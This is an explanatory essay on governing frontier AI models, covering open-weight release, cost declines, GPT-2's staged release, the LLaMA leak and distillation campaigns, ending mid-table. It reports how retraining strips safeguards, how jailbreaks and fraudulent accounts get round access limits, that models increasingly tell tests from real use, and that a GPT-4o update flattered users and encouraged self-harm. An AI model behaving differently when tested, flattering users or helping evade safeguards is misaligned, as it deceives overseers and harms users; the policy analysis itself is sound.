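# Governing AI models that spread after release and cannot be inspected from outside

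## Why rules for AI depend on foresight and on access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at a given date. A few companies build these models. Governments have begun to write rules for them, largely because a model that writes software and explains biology might also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. These rules are hard to write because an ability that one company has today tends to reach many others within months or a few years, and a rule addressed to the first company does not bind the rest. They are also hard to write because the company that built a model holds most of the information a government would need to judge it.

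The companies share part of the concern. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. This case involved both difficulties, since the developers knew of the doubt first, from their own assessments, and their competitors were likely to reach the same abilities later.

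### Models, weights and safeguards

A model of this kind is a large network of simple processing units in layers, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the network on very large amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong, so no engineer sets them by hand. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model, copy it, or train it further.

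Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Running a finished model costs far less. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers or a partner's. Customers use the model through a chat website or an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive outputs. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download.

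This choice largely determines how effective safeguards are. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. In a closed service, every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can screen and record requests, suspend customers and fix gaps as they are found. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the filters. The refusals that training builds into the model hold up somewhat better, but further training can remove those too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work laborious.

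Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate why mistakes are harder to correct in an open-weight model than in a closed one. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that this model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI cannot change or recall those copies. If the company took down its own page, the model would be harder to find, but people who already had the file could keep using and sharing it.

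Publishing a model's weights can be worthwhile. It lets independent researchers study a strong model from the inside, as happened with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and keeps control of the technology from concentrating in a few companies. For rule-makers, the important difference is that a company can withdraw or restore API access at any time but cannot undo publication.

### The channels of spread

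Publication is the most visible way for an ability to spread beyond its developer, but weights can also be leaked by someone with legitimate access or stolen by an intruder. Meta gave its model LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues add that weights can be stolen before a model is released. A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover such a theft.

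Distillation lets a developer copy some of the abilities of somebody else's model without access to its weights. The developer sends the model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the outputs.

Independent development needs no contact with the original model. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind seems to have had a better one, Gopher, by that December, but didn't announce it until a year later. DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold 2, dates from November 2020, and two years later a group of outside researchers published an equivalent that anyone could use. Anderljung and colleagues, who collected these cases, warn that they are not necessarily typical, but say that other developers commonly match or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years. Open-weight models have lately followed more closely. Epoch AI, a research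 group that tracks AI progress, puts them three to seven months behind closed models in 2025 and 2026 in its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

People can also use a forbidden ability through a closed service, without taking the model's weights. Some use a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. Others use an account that the developer would have refused them had it known who they were. In both cases the developer keeps some control, because it can notice the pattern, close the account and fix the safeguard. It has no such control over a stolen copy, or over a model that a rival has distilled or built independently.

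### Why abilities spread when nothing leaks

Independent development would be a slow channel if a model of a given ability always cost as much to build as it did the first time. The cost falls, and quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what this does to the distribution of abilities. In their model, money buys computing operations, at a rate that improves as chips improve, and operations buy performance, at a rate that improves as training methods improve. Together these make performance p a function of the investment i:

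p = fₜ(i), with fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

The second expression means that the same investment buys more performance in period t + 1 than in period t. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and it benefits everyone, including the richest developers. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time, so more actors can afford it, which they call the access effect.

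Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite rates of improvement in chips and algorithms that roughly account for the drop. The number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the four years. Better algorithms halved the number of operations needed about every nine months, a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together, these improvements would reduce the cost about 160-fold, compared with the actual fall of about 200-fold.

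To show how efficiency improvements affect developers with different budgets, they imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A model acquires an ability called Capability X once its performance passes a certain threshold. At first, none of the three can afford a model that reaches it. As efficiency improves, the large developer crosses the threshold first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer's models are well past the threshold, so it keeps its lead even though all three have Capability X.

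A model's lead over its rivals matters most in a market, but with a dangerous ability it may matter more whether a model has reached the threshold at all. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is still dangerous when the leading model can do more. The lead helps where a stronger model can defend against a weaker one, for instance by finding flaws in software before an attacker's model does. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security but are more doubtful about biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

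Their basic picture is incomplete, as they acknowledge. Leading companies have increased their budgets. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. This spending widens their lead, and so do the methods that developers no longer publish. Leaks, theft and open weights narrow it, since they let others use a model without paying to train it. Some dangerous abilities also don't need a large budget. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-3 did, and tools like it could matter a great deal for biological weapons. So the idea that dangers appear first at the largest developers and then spread fits general-purpose models better than specialised ones.

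The cost of using a model seems to have fallen even faster than the cost of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

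Costs fall by a factor of 13 each year, so a job that costs C today costs C ÷ 13ᵗ after t years. A job that needs $10,000 worth of model use today would cost about $2,770 after six months, because the divisor is the square root of 13, or about 3.6. The same job would cost about $770 after a year and $59 after two years.

A constant rate is a simplification that understates the decline in the early months. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the initial rate, the cost would fall nearly ninefold in six months. Some of that drop may reflect pricing more than technology, since the only company with a new ability can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of useful work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of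 5- to 10-fold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold. Over two years, that is still a 25- to 100-fold decline.

A low price of use lets more people apply an ability on a large scale once they have access to the model, through an API or a downloaded file. These figures do not show that a newcomer could build the model, because a company may spend heavily on training precisely to get a small model that runs cheaply.

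### Rules before the spread

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in its life a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his account of what comes later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

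Collingridge looked for ways to decide sensibly while a technology's effects are still unknown. Genus and Stirling list several of them, including keeping a range of options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. By that standard, publishing a frontier model's weights is close to a worst case. Collingridge considered late control expensive, but late control over published weights is impossible, so a government that wants to act has to turn to something else, such as the computers that run the model or the systems an attacker might target.

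Anderljung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that abilities spread through publication, imitation or theft. Because of this "proliferation problem" and the lack of warning, a government may discover that a model was worth containing only after someone has published, rebuilt or stolen it. They therefore want oversight to begin during development, with risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, reports to regulators and perhaps licences.

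There are two reasons to read the argument with some care. Several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Such rules would burden these companies, but the companies might also gain from limits on open-weight competitors. Also, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Their case rested on the next generations of models, as any case for foresight must, and this makes it easy to doubt.

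Acting early also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": a rule made before the evidence is in may do nothing or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes no position on whether warnings of the most extreme risks are right, but cautions that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely. It also points out that existing law already provides some oversight. When Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, American courts dealt with it under existing law. This is of limited help here, because courts mostly act after the harm, and by then a model's weights may be on thousands of computers.

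The severity of the dilemma depends partly on institutions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and is not fixed, so deliberate regulation can soften it. This seems right for frontier models in one specific way, because some people know much more than others about a model early on.

### Evidence inside companies

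Collingridge wrote about consequences that nobody could yet know, but with a frontier model somebody often knows something about them or could find out. If Pilz and colleagues are right that the largest developers generally discover new abilities first, the first evidence of a dangerous ability will usually be in those developers' test results. A government has until others catch up to prepare defences or write a rule, and Pilz and colleagues want developers to share information during that time. A government that learns of the ability only when the public does has already lost part of that time, and it has lost all of it if the developer publishes the weights on the same day.

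Developers have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Competition and fear of misuse partly explain this secrecy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential, but they object that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. Assessors can rarely tell from these the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that let outsiders see more usually do so under private contracts, and they have a good deal of influence over the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its findings.

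What an outsider can learn depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send requests and read the answers, as a customer would. White-box access also opens the weights and internal workings, so the examiner can study how the model arrives at an answer, or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. As models get better at this, good behaviour in a test proves less, and white-box access matters more. Organisational access covers the company's training processes, use of computing power, internal records and staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have it because some risks, such as poor protection against theft and the company's internal use of unreleased models, do not show up in any test of a released model.

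Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government or university can study its internal workings, but nobody can withdraw it. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, and decides how much of it outsiders can see. Outsiders therefore get their best view of a model when it is too late to affect the decision to publish it. A government that wants to examine a model before publication needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to require access.

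It also needs people who know what to look for. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support among the requirements for controlling a technological risk. Three public bodies now try to supply some of these for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

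## GPT-2 and LLaMA: two early releases and how fast they were copied

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, and two students published their own version six months later. Meta's LLaMA, meant only for approved researchers, leaked in 2023. Both models are far behind current ones, but they remain useful cases because the developers and their critics made predictions at the time that can now be checked.

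### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

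OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. So it published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but believed that withholding the weights would keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI also suggested that governments monitor more systematically how AI spreads and how its abilities progress.

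The idea of publishing the model in stages seems to have come later. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it switched in May to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes four stages over nine months. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the last one to 5 November.

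| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, updated report |

### What OpenAI and its partners studied between stages

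Four research groups got early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied how easily generated text fools people, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower collection of text).

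Some partners received the model itself and others only an interface for sampling from it. The agreement OpenAI drafted required a partner to report every four weeks, submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and get OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. These terms let outsiders study an unreleased model, but OpenAI chose the outsiders and could block their publications. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 report, later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which criticises developers' influence over outside assessments.

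For the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, let it write the rest, and asked people how credible the result was. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes a first round in July 2019, which used a story about North Korea and 125 people for each version of the text. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. The GPT-2 articles were the best of a larger batch, picked by hand, so the result applies to a propagandist who curates the model's output, not to automatic spam.

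A second Cornell study replaced the hand-picking with a script that removed obvious faults. People gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many participants who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. This was reasonable, since the 774-million version was already public. But a developer who only asks how much more dangerous each version is than the last could reach a dangerous model by small steps.

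A simple detector, tested on an equal mix of human and GPT-2 text, classified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, and reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model. It estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9%. On a site with a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of those posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

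The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each version produced fairly consistent propaganda. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The detector they used still caught a small share of it and almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be reason to suspect an account.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found no significant malicious code, but they did find some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who understood little about machine learning. This discussion had declined by mid-May. They did not claim to know what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

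### The students who rebuilt it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person known to have rebuilt the full-sized GPT-2 on his own. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written as ConnorJL in June 2019, he said he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, mostly in April and May. The true cost was higher because Google gave him free use of its specialised processors through a research programme. He had never worked with this type of model before. OpenAI had not published its training code or data, so he collected text from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had, and guessed several settings.

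Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers he changed his mind.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their copy of GPT-2 in August. They were also new to language modelling and also used processors that Google provided. They adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and reported that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets. OpenAI released its own full model more than two months later.

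These were only the public cases. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it was completing the staged release anyway to give the field an example of the whole process.

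### What a GPT-2 costs now

The price of rebuilding GPT-2 has kept falling. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has been working to train a model as cheaply as possible that matches GPT-2's combined score on 22 standard tests. His *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* estimates from public accounts of the training run that the original cost about $43,000, for 32 processors running 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

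In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy's open training program, nanochat, could slightly beat GPT-2 after 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). At about $24 an hour, the run cost $288. The time fell to 3.04 hours, or $73, by 29 January 2026 and to 2.02 hours, or about $48, by 4 March. According to nanochat's project page, the run could cost as little as $15 on spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount. The software company Apidog reports that the latest record is 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly rate.

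Karpathy calculates a 600-fold decline over the seven years to January 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and suspects this is an underestimate. He credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. Data can matter more than expected. Between early February and early March 2026, the time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours when the project switched to a different training dataset.

An even lower cost is often quoted for "GPT-2", but it refers to the smallest version, which OpenAI published on the first day. Karpathy trained one of these for $20 in May 2024 (Willison, 2024). Programmers have since competed publicly to do this in the shortest time. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the competition as a measure of progress in AI research; the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

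These prices each cover a single successful run and leave out earlier experiments and people's time. They still give a fair idea of how much easier it becomes to copy a withheld model. Training the full GPT-2 took tens of thousands of dollars or a sponsor in 2019, and today takes an afternoon and less than the price of a textbook.

### Whether withholding it was a mistake

OpenAI correctly predicted that others could reproduce the model, and they did so within months. It was also right that people would find machine-written text convincing and that such text would be hard to detect. But its forecast of misuse was at least premature. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

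It is hard to say how much the lack of observed misuse proves. OpenAI could see only public forums, and the strongest version was unavailable for most of the period. But anyone could use the half-sized version from August, and the Cornell results suggest it was nearly as persuasive.

The critics thought the delay achieved little. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate, and that two beginners had just shown it was not. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from other large language models, so withholding them hurt the defenders. The second argument is weaker. OpenAI found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. Training on samples from the largest model helped RoBERTa, and OpenAI had published such samples in May without publishing the model.

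Commentators agreed less about what a developer should do when it is unsure. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, argued for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to settle the matter. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research can continue safely only if researchers consider misuse before they publish. On this view, OpenAI's decision was valuable because it started that habit, even if GPT-2 was harmless.

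There is some evidence of such a habit. GROVER's developers also released their model in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. Leahy's change of mind is perhaps the clearest example, since he had a finished model and a publication date. But these choices were voluntary, and the people making them happened to be persuadable. The Brown students weighed the same arguments and still published.

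*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed making staged release more formal by having a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut them off.

In 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compared the forecast to a trader's bet on the market, which can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024). This makes him wary of giving governments powers based on imagined future risks, since he thinks they seldom give powers up. He still supports OpenAI's suggestion that governments monitor how AI develops and spreads. That seems the sounder part of the 2019 announcement, because monitoring would have been useful whether the misuse came early, late or not at all.

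### The LLaMA leak

A staged release can also fail because somebody leaks the next stage. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Meta took a greater risk with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023. LLaMA was a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for access, and Meta gave the weights to those it approved. Meta said it wanted to help them make language models more robust and reduce bias, toxic output and misinformation.

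On 3 March a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others. There is no central copy to take down. The rest of the month went quickly:

- **10 March:** Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, from about 14 gigabytes to about 4.
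- **13 March:** Researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion model that followed instructions. They had bought 52,000 sample instructions and answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and spent less than $100 on the fine-tuning.
- **30 March:** A team from several American universities presented Vicuna. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion version on about 70,000 conversations that users of ChatGPT had shared online, and put the training cost at about $300.

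The original LLaMA only continued text, much as GPT-2 had, and it took some skill to get a useful answer from it. Alpaca and Vicuna behaved more like ChatGPT because they were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The Vicuna team estimated that their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they used GPT-4, another OpenAI model, as the judge and called the test unscientific.

The six hundred dollars spent in 2023 covered only the last step of building a language model, starting from one that Meta had already paid to train. According to Meta's paper, training the largest LLaMA took about a million hours of processor time, which would have cost well over a million dollars to rent.

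### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accusing the company of releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections even though it should have known that the model would spread (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). They said that ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from somebody pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA complied.

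In their letter, the senators accepted that publishing models lets more people find and fix weaknesses and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. But they objected that Meta could no longer correct a model that anyone could download. They had little evidence of harm so far. Their examples were people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and the wrong and troubling answers that had led Stanford to take down its Alpaca demo. They also wrote that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model for fraud and cybercrime.

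Most of the letter consists of questions, which show how little the senators could learn from outside. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, and what it had done since to track the copies. They found the research paper and the short public description of the model thin on safety compared with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a closed environment instead of the weights. This was probably the most useful question, because training LLaMA to refuse to write the fake letter from a son would not have helped for long once other people held the weights.

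Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". The experts VentureBeat interviewed saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI while Congress was considering regulation. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI.

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. This time it included chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests and a long account of its safety tests, so the senators' complaint about documentation may have had some effect, though their complaint about distribution had none. When Meta published a much larger model, Llama 3.1, a year later, Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not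 stop rival states from getting them, because their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

### Rebuilding a model and copying a file

GPT-2 spread because other people built their own versions. This took months, skill, and either money or a sponsor, and each version only approximated the original. The delay also gave OpenAI time to talk to several of the groups and try to persuade them before they published. With LLaMA, people shared exact copies of the model, so they didn't need to understand how Meta had trained it. The person who posted the link did not have to justify that decision to anyone.

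A developer can make its model harder to rebuild by keeping its data and methods secret, though GPT-2 suggests that the delay lasts months at most when the model is cheap to train. Secrecy about methods does not stop people from copying the model file itself. The developer has to protect that file, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out this trade-off in 2019, when OpenAI was sharing its unreleased model with four partners under contract. Blumenthal and Hawley had to ask Meta how many people had received LLaMA.

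## Distillation: copying abilities through a public interface

Stanford's Alpaca was a small and cheap case of distillation. American AI companies now accuse Chinese competitors of doing the same with tens of millions of requests. In a closed release the developer keeps the weights, so how well the release contains a model's abilities depends largely on how much others can copy from the model's answers.

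### How distillation works

A developer chooses prompts that exercise the ability it wants to copy, such as programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Then it trains a weaker model, the student, until the student is likely to write the same answers itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the saved answers:

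L(θ) = −[ln p_θ(y₁ | x) + ln p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower that probability was.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the teacher answers in three steps: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102. For simplicity, treat each step as a single token. Before training, the student gives the steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.71. After training, the step probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.68 and the loss is 0.38. With enough examples, the student learns the method and can use it on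 other numbers. It would have much less to learn from if the teacher had written only "102", which is why distillers particularly want a model's written reasoning.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone, but customers of a closed model generally cannot see them. Today people mostly use the word to mean prompting one model to produce training data for another, as Toner (2026) used it in testimony to the US Senate.

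Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. However, OpenAI does not let customers use its outputs to imitate its frontier models.

### What the student learns

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's outputs and published their weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares R1 with four of these smaller models, all built on Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The comparison uses AIME and MATH, which consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

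| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is within 5 points of R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. Procedures seem to transfer better than breadth of knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Ho also suspects that distilled models do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its range of abilities.

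To distill R1, DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Ho says the student models had access to R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes ordinary training on R1's text. The second account fits a collection of written examples better. If it is right, an outsider could distill any closed model that shows its reasoning in much the same way.

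Distillation does not replace the rest of training. DeepSeek's student models started as finished language models that someone else had paid to train. Ho adds that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own scored attempts, and a distiller still has to build the systems for that.

A distilled model can easily lack its teacher's safeguards. The student is trained only to imitate the teacher's collected answers, so if these are all solutions to programming problems, it sees no refusals to imitate. Filters and account monitoring are systems separate from the teacher model, so imitating its answers does not copy them. A distiller could add its own safeguards, but the method does not require it.

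Distillation may also transfer abilities that the prompts did not cover. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes internal research in which distillation from a frontier model helped a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even though the exchanges contained little about either subject. The proposed explanation is that general reasoning carries over and is useful in almost every subject. This is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion and gives no figures for the experiments.

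### The allegations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it put them in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately responded, according to Reuters' account in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The memo mainly concerned the training of R1's successor. It remains unclear how much R1 itself depended on OpenAI's outputs.

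Google reported in the same month that companies were trying to clone its model Gemini, and described one attempt that used 100,000 queries, but it did not name the companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

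Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers who open accounts under false identities. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
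|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
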